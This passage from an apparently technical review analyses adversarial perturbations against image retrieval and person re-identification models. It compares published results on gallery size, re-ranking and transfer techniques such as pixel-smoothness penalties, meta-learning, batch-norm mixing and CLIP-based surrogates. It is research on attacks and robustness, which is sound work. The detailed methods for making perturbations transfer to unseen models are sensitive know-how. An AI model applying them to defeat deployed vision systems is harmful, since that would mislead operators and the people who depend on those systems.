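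Meivar and Avidan used 5% of the unrelated images to predict mAP in a gallery of 100 million, with a mean error of about 0.005. They tested their formula only on clean queries, but it should also apply to a perturbed query, which is another point in the same embedding space. However, the formula assumes that the unrelated images are picked at random, and benchmark builders often pick hard ones on purpose.

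### One perturbation on Oxford and Paris

Li and colleagues computed their universal perturbations on photographs from SfM-30k, so every gallery in their tests was new to the attack. For ResNet101 with GeM pooling, the list-wise pattern reduced mAP by almost the same proportion on Oxford5k (63%) and Paris6k (65%, from 90.66 to 32.07). The two reductions differ more for the other networks. The table gives the drop in mAP for each model under its own list-wise pattern, calculated from the published scores.

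| Model | Oxford5k | Paris6k | Revisited Oxford, Easy | Revisited Oxford, Hard | Revisited Paris, Easy | Revisited Paris, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, MAC | 51% | 37% | 52% | 61% | 42% | 50% |
| AlexNet, GeM | 56% | 50% | 55% | 63% | 54% | 55% |
| VGG-16, MAC | 56% | 71% | 60% | 56% | 74% | 79% |
| VGG-16, GeM | 51% | 63% | 51% | 52% | 68% | 72% |
| ResNet101, MAC | 58% | 59% | 61% | 59% | 62% | 71% |
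| ResNet101, GeM | 63% | 65% | 64% | 66% | 67% | 80% |

AlexNet loses more retrieval performance on Oxford5k, VGG-16 loses more on Paris6k, and ResNet101 loses about the same on both. For AlexNet and VGG-16, the dataset with the larger loss is the same under the cluster-label and pair-wise patterns, so the difference probably isn't specific to one pattern. Neither dataset is easier to attack across all networks, because the one with the larger loss depends on the network. Gallery size can't explain this, since the two galleries are also similar in size.

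The comparison changes the queries along with the gallery, since Oxford queries search Oxford images and Paris queries search Paris images. The perturbation may move the Paris queries further in VGG-16's embedding space, or the Paris gallery may hold more images near where they land. Merging the two revisited galleries would help separate these explanations with almost no extra work. The perturbed Oxford queries would then search 11,315 images instead of 4,993, with their embeddings and true matches unchanged. Li and colleagues also give no drop rate for queries and galleries from SfM-30k, so their results show that the attack works on new galleries but not how much effectiveness it loses there.

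### Easy and hard matches for the same queries

The Easy and Hard protocols come closer to a controlled comparison. They use the same photographs, the same perturbation and nearly the same queries (a query drops out if it has no matches under a protocol), so the embeddings are identical and only which images count as true matches changes.

On revisited Paris, all six models have a higher drop rate under Hard than under Easy. The difference is largest for ResNet101 with GeM pooling, at 80% under Hard and 67% under Easy. Measured in points, however, this model loses more under Easy (61 points, from 90.33 to 29.60) than under Hard (41 points, from 51.69 to 10.35). On revisited Oxford, only the two AlexNet models have a clearly higher drop rate under Hard, while the other four differ by 4 points or less in either direction.

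From the angle bound alone, we would expect the opposite for Paris, because hard matches usually start further from the query and so have a weaker guarantee of moving away. But they also start with a smaller margin over unrelated images, so a small shift in relative distances may be enough to rank many of those images above them. An easy match can lose a lot of similarity and still rank near the top. The results for Paris fit this explanation, but Li and colleagues don't report the distances that would confirm it.

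### Galleries from 607 to 36,558 images

Visual place recognition, which finds where a photograph was taken by retrieving photographs with known locations, provides a wider range of gallery sizes. Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, attacked two models, SuperVLAD and BoQ, on four galleries. With ε = 1, the attack reduced rank-1 to 0.2% or less on all four, including one with only 607 images. Because rank-1 was close to zero on every gallery, these results cannot show whether gallery size affects the attack.

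Kira and colleagues also trained hardened versions of the models to resist attack. These keep part of their accuracy under attack, which makes the galleries easier to compare. The scores below are rank-1 for the hardened SuperVLAD at ε = 2. The clean scores cover all queries, but the attacked scores cover at most 1,000 per gallery, so the drop rates are approximate.

| Gallery | Images | Clean | Attacked | Drop rate |
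|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPED | 607 | 68.9 | 45.1 | 35% |
| Pitts30k | 10,000 | 90.7 | 76.4 | 16% |
| Nordland | 27,592 | 68.7 | 24.7 | 64% |
| MSLS | 36,558 | 59.4 | 38.0 | 36% |

The damage doesn't follow gallery size. The smallest and largest galleries have nearly the same drop rate, and Pitts30k, with 16 times as many images as SPED, has less than half SPED's drop. But these galleries differ in much more than size. SPED has one true match per query, while Nordland accepts any frame within ten frames of the right one, and both include large changes of season or lighting. The attacker also uses the embeddings of the gallery under attack to compute each perturbation. A new gallery therefore changes how the attack moves the query as well as which images surround it, so the two stages are no longer separate.

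### Adding unrelated images

To isolate the effect of gallery size, a researcher would keep the perturbed queries fixed and add unrelated images, called distractors, to the gallery in steps. Distractor sets already exist for landmarks and re-ID, and researchers have long used them with clean queries. Radenović and colleagues published R1M, a set of one million distractors, with the revisited Oxford and Paris datasets. The re-ID dataset Market-1501 has 500,000 distractors. *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification* (2017) reports the re-ID model TriNet's scores on clean queries as the gallery grows from 19,732 to 519,732 images.

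| Model and test, clean queries | Original gallery, mAP | With distractors, mAP |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 with GeM, revisited Oxford, Medium | 64.7 | 45.2 |
| ResNet101 with GeM, revisited Oxford, Hard | 38.5 | 19.9 |
| ResNet101 with GeM, revisited Paris, Medium | 77.2 | 52.3 |
| ResNet101 with GeM, revisited Paris, Hard | 56.3 | 24.7 |
| TriNet, Market-1501 | 69.1 | 53.6 |

Adding distractors to the gallery affects the top results less than it affects mAP. On revisited Paris under the Medium protocol, the million distractors lower the share of true matches among the first ten results only from 98.1% to 95.3%. TriNet's rank-1 falls from 84.9 to 74.7.

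Nobody appears to have published the same measurement for perturbed queries with either set, so the effect of gallery size on these attacks has not been isolated. Tolias et al. and Croce et al., for example, attacked queries on the revisited Oxford and Paris benchmarks, whose own galleries hold only a few thousand images. The published drop rates therefore describe galleries far smaller than a commercial search engine's.

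The clean results can't fill the gap, because it matters which images are added as well as how many. On *ILIAS* (2025), a benchmark of photographs of particular objects, one model scored 41.8 with 5 million random distractors, 34.3 with 5 million chosen to resemble the objects in the queries, and 28.9 with all 100 million. It takes about 26 million random images to lower the score as much as the 5 million chosen ones.

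To build R1M, Radenović and colleagues started from about 4.1 million photographs and kept the million that most often outranked true matches for the 70 clean queries. These images lie close to the clean queries but may not lie close to the attacked ones, so R1M could lower clean scores a great deal while lowering attacked scores less than a random million images would. R1M also affects the two datasets differently. *Instance Image Retrieval by Learning Purely From Within the Dataset* (2022) finds that more R1M images lie among the true matches of Paris queries than of Oxford queries.

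The Market-1501 distractors might have the opposite bias. According to *Re-ID done right* (2018), they are automatic detections that overlap every labelled person's box by less than 20%, so some probably show background or fragments of people. Such images rarely resemble a clean query. But when Zheng and colleagues perturbed a picture of a person in red, the first ten results included background images from the ordinary gallery. If perturbed queries often retrieve such images, adding half a million distractors would reduce accuracy more for perturbed queries than for clean ones. One example isn't enough to establish this, but researchers could test it with existing models and data.

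### Re-ranking the results

A system can also use the same gallery differently. Many re-ID systems re-rank their first results with a method from *Re-ranking Person Re-identification with k-reciprocal Encoding* (2017). The method finds gallery images that are among the query's nearest neighbours and also have the query among their own, then compares images by how much their sets of neighbours overlap. According to the paper, re-ranking depends heavily on the quality of the initial list, which an attack damages.

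*Person Re-identification Method Based on Color Attack and Joint Defence* tests this with three white-box attacks at ε = 5. The first pushes the query away from other images of the same person. The second is the self-metric attack of Bouniot and colleagues, a displacement attack. The third, a colour attack, pushes the query away from copies of itself with a random rectangle turned grey. The scores are for Market-1501.

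| Attack | Rank-1 | Rank-1, re-ranked | mAP | mAP, re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 90.2 | 72.2 | 84.7 |
| Push from the same person's images | 8.1 | 13.2 | 4.3 | 13.0 |
| Self-metric | 15.7 | 17.6 | 11.1 | 20.0 |
| Colour | 13.3 | 14.2 | 9.6 | 16.1 |

Re-ranking recovers only a little of the lost accuracy. Under the self-metric attack, it shrinks the drop in mAP from 85% to 76%, but more than 80% of queries still return the wrong person first. On DukeMTMC, it similarly raises mAP from 10.4 to 19.8 under the same attack. mAP gains more than rank-1, probably because the true matches in the gallery are unaltered and still lie close to one another, so if one stays near the top, re-ranking can raise the others. None of the three attacks was optimised against re-ranking, and one that was might remove even this gain.

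Landmark systems often use query expansion instead, which averages the query's embedding with those of its first results and searches again. *ILIAS* reports that, on clean queries, expansion helps when some true matches are already near the top but harms many queries whose first results are poor, because it mixes in irrelevant images. A successful attack also makes the first results poor, so query expansion could well worsen the damage.

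## Training perturbations to work on models and datasets not seen before

Changing the gallery does not change the perturbed query's embedding, but a new model computes a different embedding, which the perturbation may hardly move. Li and colleagues' universal landmark patterns reduced the retrieval score by about 61% on the networks they were trained on but only about 16% on others. Several re-ID attacks are designed to narrow this gap by changing how the attacker trains the perturbation, often with a simple loss.

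### A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels

Ding, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Universal Person Re-Identification Attack*, the journal version of their 2019 paper, call their method MUAP, for "more universal adversarial perturbation". It adds one fixed pattern u to every query q, giving q′ = q + u, and trains the pattern to lower

L = L_AP + λ L_MI

L_AP is their list-wise loss, the smooth approximation of average precision. L_MI is the "model-insensitive" term. In the version they adopted, it is

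L_MI = Σ ( (∂x q′)² + (∂y q′)² )

where the sum runs over all pixels, and ∂x and ∂y are the differences between a pixel and its horizontal and vertical neighbours. The weight λ is 10. L_AP depends on the surrogate's embeddings, while L_MI can be computed from the pixels alone.

If three neighbouring pixels all have the value 100, a perturbation of +10, −10, +10 turns them into 110, 90, 110, and the penalty is 20² + 20² = 800. A perturbation of +10, +10, +10 changes each pixel by the same amount, but its penalty is zero. The term therefore favours smooth patterns over fine noise, because Ding and colleagues expect fine noise to be more closely tied to one network. Image-processing researchers use a similar quantity, total variation, to remove noise from photographs.

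Because the term is computed on the perturbed photograph, patterns that soften the photograph's own edges also lower it. Where brightness steps from 80 to 120 between neighbouring pixels, adding 10 to the first and subtracting 10 from the second reduces the penalty from 1,600 to 400. A universal pattern can do this only for edges that many photographs share. Averaged over the training images, the penalty for two neighbouring pixels is lowest when the pattern's step between them cancels the step in the average image. The average re-ID image is a blurred standing figure, which would explain why Ding and colleagues found a human-like silhouette in every pattern they trained with the term.

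Each pattern was trained on 800 images from one dataset, using one surrogate model, with ε = 10 and nothing held out. Each image in a batch of 32 served as a query against the rest. Five networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16, SENet-154 and ShuffleNet) were tested against one another. The table gives average mAP drop rates, calculated from the published scores, for victim models trained on DukeMTMC. The cross-dataset results use patterns trained on MSMT17.

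| Difference between surrogate and victim | Class-based loss | List-wise loss | List-wise loss and pixel term |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 98.5% | 94.5% |
| Architecture | 35.8% | 47.3% | 80.5% |
| Training dataset | 52.3% | 64.5% | 88.6% |
| Both | 28.2% | 31.8% | 82.2% |

Replacing the class-based loss with the list-wise one raises the drop rate by 15 points when the surrogate is also the victim, but by less than 4 when both architecture and dataset change. Adding the pixel term lowers the drop rate by 4 points in the first case and raises it by 50 in the second. For patterns made on a DukeMTMC ResNet-50 and tested on a DenseNet-121, the drop rate is 29.75% with the class-based loss, 33.61% with the list-wise loss and 75.96% with the pixel term. The change is largest for patterns made on ShuffleNet, a small network with unusual operations. With the list-wise loss, these patterns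 removed 10% to 14% of the other networks' mAP without the pixel term and 78% to 85% with it.

With the term, changing the dataset as well as the architecture makes little difference on average (82.2% against 80.5%). Much of the damage may therefore come from something all pedestrian photographs share, such as the silhouette, rather than from what the surrogate learned. Testing a smooth, person-shaped pattern made without a surrogate would help measure this share of the damage, but Ding and colleagues report no such control.

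The weight of the term also matters. In a cross-model test at ε = 6, the drop rate was 13.54% without the term and 47.02% at the best weight. A version with absolute differences instead of squares reached only 33.32%, and fell below the drop rate without the term when its weight was too high. Ding and colleagues chose the weight by its effect on an unseen model, so an attacker doing the same would need a second model for tuning.

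The method extends to video, where the attacker adds the same pattern to every frame. On MARS, a video re-ID dataset, the term raised the drop rate from 45.18% to 86.50% for patterns transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. The gain varied widely between pairs of models. The drop rate rose from 7.45% to 80.28% when patterns were transferred from ShuffleNet to VGG-19, but only from 52.34% to 59.91% when they were transferred from DenseNet-121 to ShuffleNet.

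### Holding out a second dataset

Another approach is to simulate transfer during training using meta-learning, or "learning to learn", which was originally developed to help models adapt quickly to new tasks. An attacker can make a trial update to the perturbation using some of the training material, test the result on material held out from that update, and use the test result to correct the original perturbation.

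Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Attack Real-World Models for Person Re-identification via Virtual-Guided Meta-Learning*, applied this to a universal pattern. They held out PersonX, a synthetic dataset made with a game engine, which shows each figure from evenly spaced viewpoints. Each round has three steps:

1. Add the current pattern to a batch of real photographs, compute the attack loss, and move a temporary copy of the pattern one step.
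2. Add the temporary copy to a batch of PersonX images and compute the same loss.
3. Add the two losses together and use their gradient to update the original pattern.

The loss resembles the earlier landmark objectives. It groups each dataset's embeddings into 512 clusters, pushes the query away from its nearest cluster centre and pulls it towards the farthest and second-nearest centres. All three steps use the same surrogate, so training simulates transfer to new images but not to new networks.

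The ablation compares holding out the second dataset to pooling it with the first. The victim is IDE, a plain ResNet-50 re-ID model trained on MSMT17. Its mAP before the attack is 42.3, and the perturbation bound ε is 8.

| Second dataset | mAP, attack from DukeMTMC | mAP, attack from Market-1501 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Real, pooled | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Real, held out | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| PersonX, pooled | 4.6 | 5.5 |
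| PersonX, held out | 3.5 | 3.4 |

Holding out the second dataset beat pooling it every time, but only by small margins because the basic attack already removed about 87% of mAP. The gain was also small against the part-based PCB model, although the attack had more room to improve there. On DukeMTMC, patterns from Market-1501 reduced PCB's mAP from 68.0 to 26.9, compared with 29.0 for a universal attack that uses almost the same losses without meta-learning.

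### Adding a change of colour

In 2022, Yang, Weng and colleagues, in *Towards Robust Person Re-identification by Defending Against Universal Attackers*, combined the universal pattern with a learned change of colour. Cameras record colours differently, and re-ID models are sensitive to such shifts. The perturbed query is

x̃ = f(x) + δ

where δ is the fixed pattern and f maps each colour to a slightly different one. The attack learns f at 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 reference colours and interpolates between them. Two pixels of the same green always receive the same colour change, wherever they are in the image. The two parts share one budget, ε = 8. The loss is the reversed triplet loss, and PersonX is again the held-out dataset.

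The next table gives mAP for attacks between IDE and PCB, both trained on Market-1501. "Held out" means training also used PersonX for the rehearsal.

| Attack | IDE to PCB | IDE to PCB, held out | PCB to IDE | PCB to IDE, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 76.7 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Pattern | 55.6 | 60.4 | 33.9 | 21.2 |
| Colour | 29.1 | 22.4 | 26.4 | 29.9 |
| Both | 22.9 | 26.6 | 15.0 | 4.4 |

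The colour change transfers from IDE to PCB much better than the pattern does, but the pattern is often more effective when only the dataset changes. Without meta-learning, patterns trained on Market-1501 cut the mAP of a DukeMTMC-trained IDE from 66.7 to 13.9, while the colour change cut it to 31.2. For PCB, the two are about equally effective between Market-1501 and DukeMTMC, but the pattern is more effective on MSMT17. It reduced mAP there to 4.0 and 5.3, compared with 8.8 and 15.9 for the colour change.

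Holding out PersonX made three of the six attacks in the table weaker, which is unsurprising because training never involves a second model. The test of model transfer is also mild, since IDE and PCB both use ResNet-50. When Bian and colleagues retrained the pattern part on IDE, it reduced another ResNet model's mAP from 85.4 to 26.3, but a DenseNet-121's only from 77.2 to 68.6.

The 2022 paper gives the clearest evidence that the rehearsal itself helps transfer between datasets. Yang and colleagues trained the combined attack on Market-1501 with four different extra datasets and tested it on an IDE model trained on DukeMTMC. The model's clean mAP is 66.7. RandPerson and UnrealPerson are larger synthetic datasets.

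| Extra dataset | mAP, pooled | mAP, held out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 | – |
| MSMT17 | 10.8 | 3.6 |
| PersonX | 10.7 | 2.4 |
| RandPerson | 9.8 | 5.7 |
| UnrealPerson | 9.1 | 4.6 |

Pooling lowered mAP by at most 2.3 points, while holding out the same images lowered it by 5.7 to 9.0 points. PersonX did best, although the other three datasets are larger. Yang and colleagues attribute PersonX's result to its balanced viewpoints.

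But the held-out data has to resemble the intended target. When the held-out data was DeepChange, a dataset in which people change clothes between photographs, mAP after the attack was 13.7, which is worse for the attacker than using no extra data.

Yang and colleagues also tried training without real photographs. When they took the trial steps on UnrealPerson and held out PersonX, the attack barely worked, lowering mAP on DukeMTMC only from 66.7 to 61.4. But in another of their tests, training on PersonX alone, without meta-learning, lowered it to 11.1. The surrogate may explain the difference, though they don't specify which one they used in either test. Their algorithm uses a re-ID model trained on the first dataset, so the surrogate in the failed attack would have learned only from synthetic people.

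### Masking the pixels that matter most to the surrogate

Subramanyam (2023), in *Meta Generative Attack on Person Reidentification*, used the mis-ranking loss to train a perturbation generator, and added a mask intended to help with new models. The surrogate's gradient shows which pixels affect its embedding most. If the generator relies on those pixels, the perturbation may work only on that surrogate, so the method darkens them before the generator sees the image:

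M = sigmoid(|gradient|), masked image = x × (1 − M)

The sigmoid of an absolute value lies between 0.5 and 1, so the formula at least halves the brightness of every pixel. Pixels with small gradients all end up close to half their original brightness, so the mask can single out important pixels only if their gradients are fairly large. The paper describes no rescaling that would make them large enough.

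To train perturbations that work on new datasets, Subramanyam held out MSMT17 in most experiments. The generator and its discriminator take a trial step on Market-1501, and then the generator is updated using the mis-ranking loss on MSMT17. The surrogate does not change, as in the two papers by Yang and colleagues. The table gives rank-1 accuracy for victim models trained on DukeMTMC, with AlignedReID as the surrogate and ε = 16.

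| Training | AlignedReID | PCB | HACNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80.5 | 84.5 | 80.1 |
| Generator alone | 21.1 | 15.7 | 21.9 |
| With mask | 21.7 | 16.0 | 22.2 |
| With MSMT17 held out | 5.7 | 12.9 | 6.6 |
| With both | 9.5 | 14.0 | 5.4 |

The mask alone slightly weakens the attack on all three victims, and adding it to meta-learning helps only on HACNN. In an earlier test on Market-1501, Subramanyam reports a 42.10% relative gain from the mask on MLFN, another re-ID model. The mask lowered MLFN's rank-1 from 3.23 to 1.87, compared with a clean score of 90.1. It lowered rank-1 by more points in a different experiment, with a generator trained on labelled MSMT17 images, where the score of OSNet, a compact re-ID network, fell from 39.45 to 33.07 on Market-1501.

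Meta-learning seems to have a much larger effect than the mask, but the ablation adds the MSMT17 images and the rehearsal together. It doesn't include a generator trained on the pooled datasets without rehearsal, so it can't show which of the two helped. Earlier results suggest that extra data alone doesn't always help. In 2021, Yang and colleagues added PersonX to the training data of Wang and colleagues' mis-ranking generator, and the attack usually became weaker.

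The choice of surrogate made an even bigger difference on HACNN. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, meta-learning with MSMT17 held out left HACNN's rank-1 accuracy on DukeMTMC almost unchanged (58.48 without meta-learning, 58.97 with it), while the ResNet-50 victim's accuracy fell from 24.86 to 7.49. With an AlignedReID surrogate, HACNN's accuracy was 21.85 even without meta-learning. Meta-learning on new data evidently doesn't help a perturbation transfer to a network that processes images differently.

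Subramanyam and Yang also differ on the best data to hold out. When transferring attacks from Market-1501 to DukeMTMC, Yang and colleagues got better results with the synthetic PersonX dataset than with MSMT17. Subramanyam's attack on the same pair was stronger with MSMT17, which left PCB's rank-1 at 21.85, compared with 31.70 for PersonX (both at ε = 8). The advantage of synthetic data may therefore depend on the type of attack, since Yang's uses a universal pattern with a colour change and Subramanyam's uses a generator.

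### MTGA: rehearsing a change of model and dataset

The Meta Transferable Generative Attack (MTGA) of Bian and colleagues holds out both a model and a dataset. It trains a perturbation generator with a displacement loss, the negative Euclidean distance between the clean and perturbed embeddings:

L_adv = −‖ M(x_adv) − M(x) ‖

M is a re-ID model, x the clean image and x_adv the perturbed one. A second loss trains the generator to fool a discriminator.

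The attacker has a "model zoo" of three surrogates and a "data zoo" of three datasets. The surrogates are IDE, PCB and a vision transformer (ViT), all trained on DukeMTMC. The datasets are DukeMTMC, CUHK03 and MSMT17. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Pick two different models, A and B, and a batch of images from each of two different datasets.
2. Perturb the first batch, measure the loss on model A, and update a temporary copy of the generator.
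3. Use the temporary copy to perturb the second batch. Erase random parts of the perturbations, and mix the normalisation statistics of model B.
4. Measure the loss on model B. This is the test error.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until there are five such tasks, each starting from the same original generator.
6. Average the five test errors and use the gradient of that average to update the original generator. Discard the temporary copies.

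Suppose the first task uses IDE with CUHK03 for the trial step and PCB with MSMT17 for the test. The trial step trains the generator to displace CUHK03 embeddings in IDE, and the test measures how well the updated generator displaces MSMT17 embeddings in PCB. If the trial step exploited a quirk of IDE, the test error stays high, and the update moves the original generator away from that solution. Because the gradient in step 6 passes through the trial step, the update moves the original generator toward a starting point that would have led to a better test result.

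A first-order approximation shows how this differs from pooling. Let θ be the generator's weights, η the size of the trial step, and g_A and g_B the gradients of the two losses at θ. The trial step gives θ′ = θ − η g_A, so

L_B(θ′) ≈ L_B(θ) − η g_A · g_B

The product g_A · g_B is large when a step that helps against model A also helps against model B. Lowering the test error therefore favors weights at which similar changes improve both attacks. Pooled training lowers the sum of the losses without favoring such weights. Bian and colleagues set η to 0.0001, so this preference is weak unless the gradients are large.

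### Random erasing of the perturbation

Re-ID models rely on different parts of a person's image, and three surrogates can't represent all of these differences. A generator could learn to disturb only the regions that matter to those three. Bian and colleagues therefore delete random blocks of the perturbation during the test step, without altering the photograph underneath.

For an image of 256 by 128 pixels, the method starts with a grid of 16 by 8 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels. With a probability of 0.8, it sets 20% of the cells, about 26 of the 128, to zero. This removes the perturbation from those blocks, so the rest of it has to displace the embedding. Erasing is meant to simulate a victim model that does not use regions on which the surrogates rely, so the generator has to spread the perturbation over the whole body.

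Bian and colleagues support this with maps of the regions each model uses, though only for a few selected images. Without erasing, the perturbed query made models attend to a different part of the person, whereas with erasing it disrupted the features of the whole person.

### Mixing batch-normalisation statistics

Two networks with the same architecture can produce different embeddings because they learned from different photographs. All three surrogates learned from DukeMTMC, so switching between them can't rehearse this difference. Bian and colleagues simulate it by altering the networks' batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each feature f with a stored mean μ and spread σ:

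f̂ = γ (f − μ) / σ + β

The network learns γ and β during training, and μ and σ record what the feature typically looked like on the training images. In the test step, the attack replaces the last two with mixtures:

μ_mix = λ μ_B + (1 − λ) μ_A
σ_mix = λ σ_B + (1 − λ) σ_A

μ_B and σ_B are the values stored in model B. μ_A and σ_A are the values that the same model would have for the dataset used in the trial step. The weight λ comes from a Beta(5, 5) distribution, so it is usually between 0.2 and 0.8.

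For example, suppose model B has a stored mean of 2 and a spread of 1 for some feature, and the other dataset would give 4 and 2. With λ = 0.5, the mixed values are 3 and 1.5. A raw value of 5 normally becomes (5 − 2) / 1 = 3 before the model applies γ and β, but with the mixed values it becomes (5 − 3) / 1.5 ≈ 1.33. The same photograph therefore gets a different embedding, as it would in a model trained on other data. The imitation is only partial because the other weights don't change.

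The mixing should have little effect in some tasks. If the trial step uses DukeMTMC images, their statistics should be close to those already stored in a model trained on DukeMTMC. Mixing should also have little effect when model B is the ViT, because standard vision transformers mostly use layer normalisation, which stores no dataset averages.

### Ablation and cost

Bian and colleagues started with a generator trained only on IDE and DukeMTMC, without meta-learning, and added the components one at a time. They tested each version on eight victim models trained on Market-1501, using Market-1501 queries and ε = 8. Both the victims' architectures and the dataset were new to the attack.

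| Training | Average mAP | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76.7 | – |
| Baseline | 45.8 | 40.2% |
| With simulated model and dataset changes | 27.2 | 64.5% |
| With random erasing as well | 25.5 | 66.7% |
| With mixed statistics as well | 23.3 | 69.6% |

The simulated changes contribute 24.3 points, most of the gain. Erasing adds 2.2 points and mixing adds 2.9. Erasing lowered mAP further on five of the eight victims, and mixing did so on all eight. Bian and colleagues designed the mixing for the cross-test setting, where queries come from a third dataset, but the paper has no ablation in that setting.

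The discriminator also helped a little. Without it, average mAP was 25.2 (a drop rate of about 67%) instead of 23.3. Zhao and colleagues' white-box attack was slightly stronger without a discriminator, so a discriminator may be more useful for transfer, although the two systems differ in many other ways.

MTGA took 11.2 hours to train, compared with 4.0 for the baseline. Both use the same generator, so perturbing a query takes the same amount of computation after training. Some of the extra training time comes from meta-learning and some from using more models, but the paper doesn't report the training time for a pooled version, which would separate the two.

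Bian and colleagues also tested three victims unlike the surrogates. Average precision fell by 83% on PASS, a re-ID model trained partly without labels, and by 86% on PGFA, which uses extra information about body position. It fell by only 48% on CLIP-ReID, which builds on a model trained with images and text. The attack clearly transfers to types of model outside its model zoo, but not equally well to all of them.

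### The loss matters less than the training material

The 24.3-point gain in the ablation comes from adding two surrogates, two datasets and meta-learning together. Bian and colleagues also trained MTGA on all the same models and datasets without meta-learning, and it reached a drop rate of 64.0%. They don't say whether this version included erasing and mixing. If it did, it should be compared with the full method, and meta-learning added 5.6 points. If it didn't, it should be compared with the 64.5% version, and meta-learning added only 0.5 points. Either way, most of the improvement over the baseline came from training on more models and datasets.

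Attacks with other losses also improved when trained on more models and datasets. Going from one surrogate model and one dataset to all three models and datasets raised the drop rate from 43.8% to 59.1% for the mis-ranking generator, from 48.1% to 62.0% for MUAP, and from 40.2% to 64.0% for plain displacement, which went from the weakest of the three to the strongest. These gains of 14 to 24 points are larger than the gap between the strongest and weakest attacks, which was 8 points with one model and dataset and 5 points with the full set. The attacks differ in more than their losses, since MUAP adds the same pattern to every query and the other two generate a new perturbation for each.

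The comparison by Yang and colleagues in 2022 comes closer to isolating the effect of the loss because both attacks use universal patterns, one trained with a displacement loss and the other with the ranking losses of Li and colleagues. The displacement loss gave the lower mAP in nine of twelve tests, including four of the six on an unseen dataset. Ranking losses use more information about the gallery, but this seems to give them no consistent advantage in transfer. Class-based objectives can also work. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) uses predicted labels to attack re-ID queries and reports more damage than earlier transfer attacks on several network types.

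However, more training material does not help every attack. When the queries came from VIPeR and the victim models were trained on Market-1501, the additional models and datasets raised the mis-ranking generator's drop rate from 35.5% to 43.7% but lowered MUAP's from 40.0% to 38.0%. Bian and colleagues added the models and datasets at once, so it is unclear which matter more. Subramanyam's HACNN results suggest that the models matter more when the victim's architecture is new. Training MTGA with three models and one dataset, then with one model and three datasets, would test this. Replacing its displacement loss with mis-ranking would show how much the loss still contributes.

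## Using vision-language and multi-modality models as surrogates

MTGA needs three re-ID models and images from three datasets. Bian and colleagues call this requirement a limitation and plan to try vision-language models such as CLIP as an alternative that needs fewer resources. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs from the internet to give an image and its caption similar embeddings.

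### Why broad training might help

Let L be the quantity that the attacker wants to raise on the victim model, such as the displacement of the query's embedding. For a small perturbation δ,

L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ g_V · δ

where g_V is the gradient of L on the victim. The attacker can't compute g_V and follows the surrogate's gradient, g_S, instead. As *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) explains, transfer therefore depends on how well the two gradients align. Any part of g_S that is peculiar to the surrogate uses up the pixel budget without reliably harming the victim.

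A re-ID model trained only on DukeMTMC pedestrians may rely on quirks of eight cameras on one campus. Training on hundreds of millions of varied images makes this less likely, and makes a model more likely to rely on features that other models also use, such as the colour of a coat. If so, more of its gradient should transfer to other models.

Some evidence comes from classification. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) used a single public CLIP model to compute universal perturbations designed to make a classifier choose a class picked by the attacker. They computed the perturbations without the target classifiers or their training data, then tested them on 85 classifiers. The best success rates were 85.1% on ImageNet and 99.4% on CIFAR-10. These results can't be attributed to CLIP alone, because the attacker also knew the class names and randomly rotated, shifted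 and rescaled the images when training the perturbations.

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) trained universal perturbations with a displacement loss averaged over several CLIP encoders. Transfer improved as the pool of encoders grew from 16 to 32 to 64. Each training step used only a quarter of the pool, favouring the encoders that the perturbation had fooled least. But the victims were other CLIP encoders and larger systems of the kind often built on them, so the result is better evidence about using many surrogates than about using a broadly trained surrogate against a narrowly trained victim.

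Broad training data alone does not make a model a good surrogate, either. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), which targets chatbots that accept images, succeeded 55.4% of the time with a CLIP surrogate matched to the victim's own encoder and 19.6% of the time with DINOv2. DINOv2 was also trained on a large and varied collection, but without text. Its network was smaller than the CLIP surrogate's, so the difference in training may not explain the whole gap.

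### Turning a photograph into five word-like tokens

Bian, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language surrogate to attack re-ID models in *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion*. Their method, AP-Attack, comes from the same group as MTGA and trains a perturbation generator to disturb separate descriptions of a person's clothes, hair, shoes and bag. They reason that an attack on the whole embedding concentrates on a few conspicuous features and leaves the rest intact.

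Re-ID datasets have identity numbers but no captions, so AP-Attack first has to learn its own descriptions:

1. CLIP's image encoder computes an embedding v for a photograph.
2. Five small networks, each with three layers, turn v into five tokens, S₁ to S₅. A token is a vector of the kind that CLIP's text encoder uses for a word, but it need not match any real word.
3. The tokens fill the blanks in a fixed sentence, which begins "A photo of a person wearing S₁ on top, S₂ underneath" and continues with blanks for hairstyle, shoes and carried items.
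4. The text encoder computes an embedding for the completed sentence.
5. Training adjusts the five networks so that this embedding is close to image embeddings of the same person and far from those of other people. Both CLIP encoders stay fixed.

(The printed training loss lacks a minus sign. Minimising it as written would push each sentence away from its own photograph.)

All five networks receive the same v, and the loss is computed only on the completed sentence, so the only thing that makes S₄ describe shoes is its place in the sentence. Bian and colleagues compared the tokens with lists of real words and show a few photographs for which the closest words fit the person. These examples make it plausible that each token describes a different attribute, but they don't measure how well the tokens separate the attributes.

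### Training the generator

The five networks are then fixed, and the generator learns to disturb their outputs. For token i, the loss is

L_i = max( ‖S′_i − N_i‖ − ‖S′_i − S_i‖ + α, 0 )

where S_i is the token of the clean photograph, S′_i that of the perturbed one, N_i the least similar token among the clean images in the batch, and α a margin. Suppose α is 0.3 and the clean token for a coat lies 1.0 away from the least similar one. Before the attack, the loss is 1.0 − 0 + 0.3 = 1.3. If the perturbation moves the token to 0.7 from its clean value and 0.4 from the other, the loss reaches 0.4 − 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.

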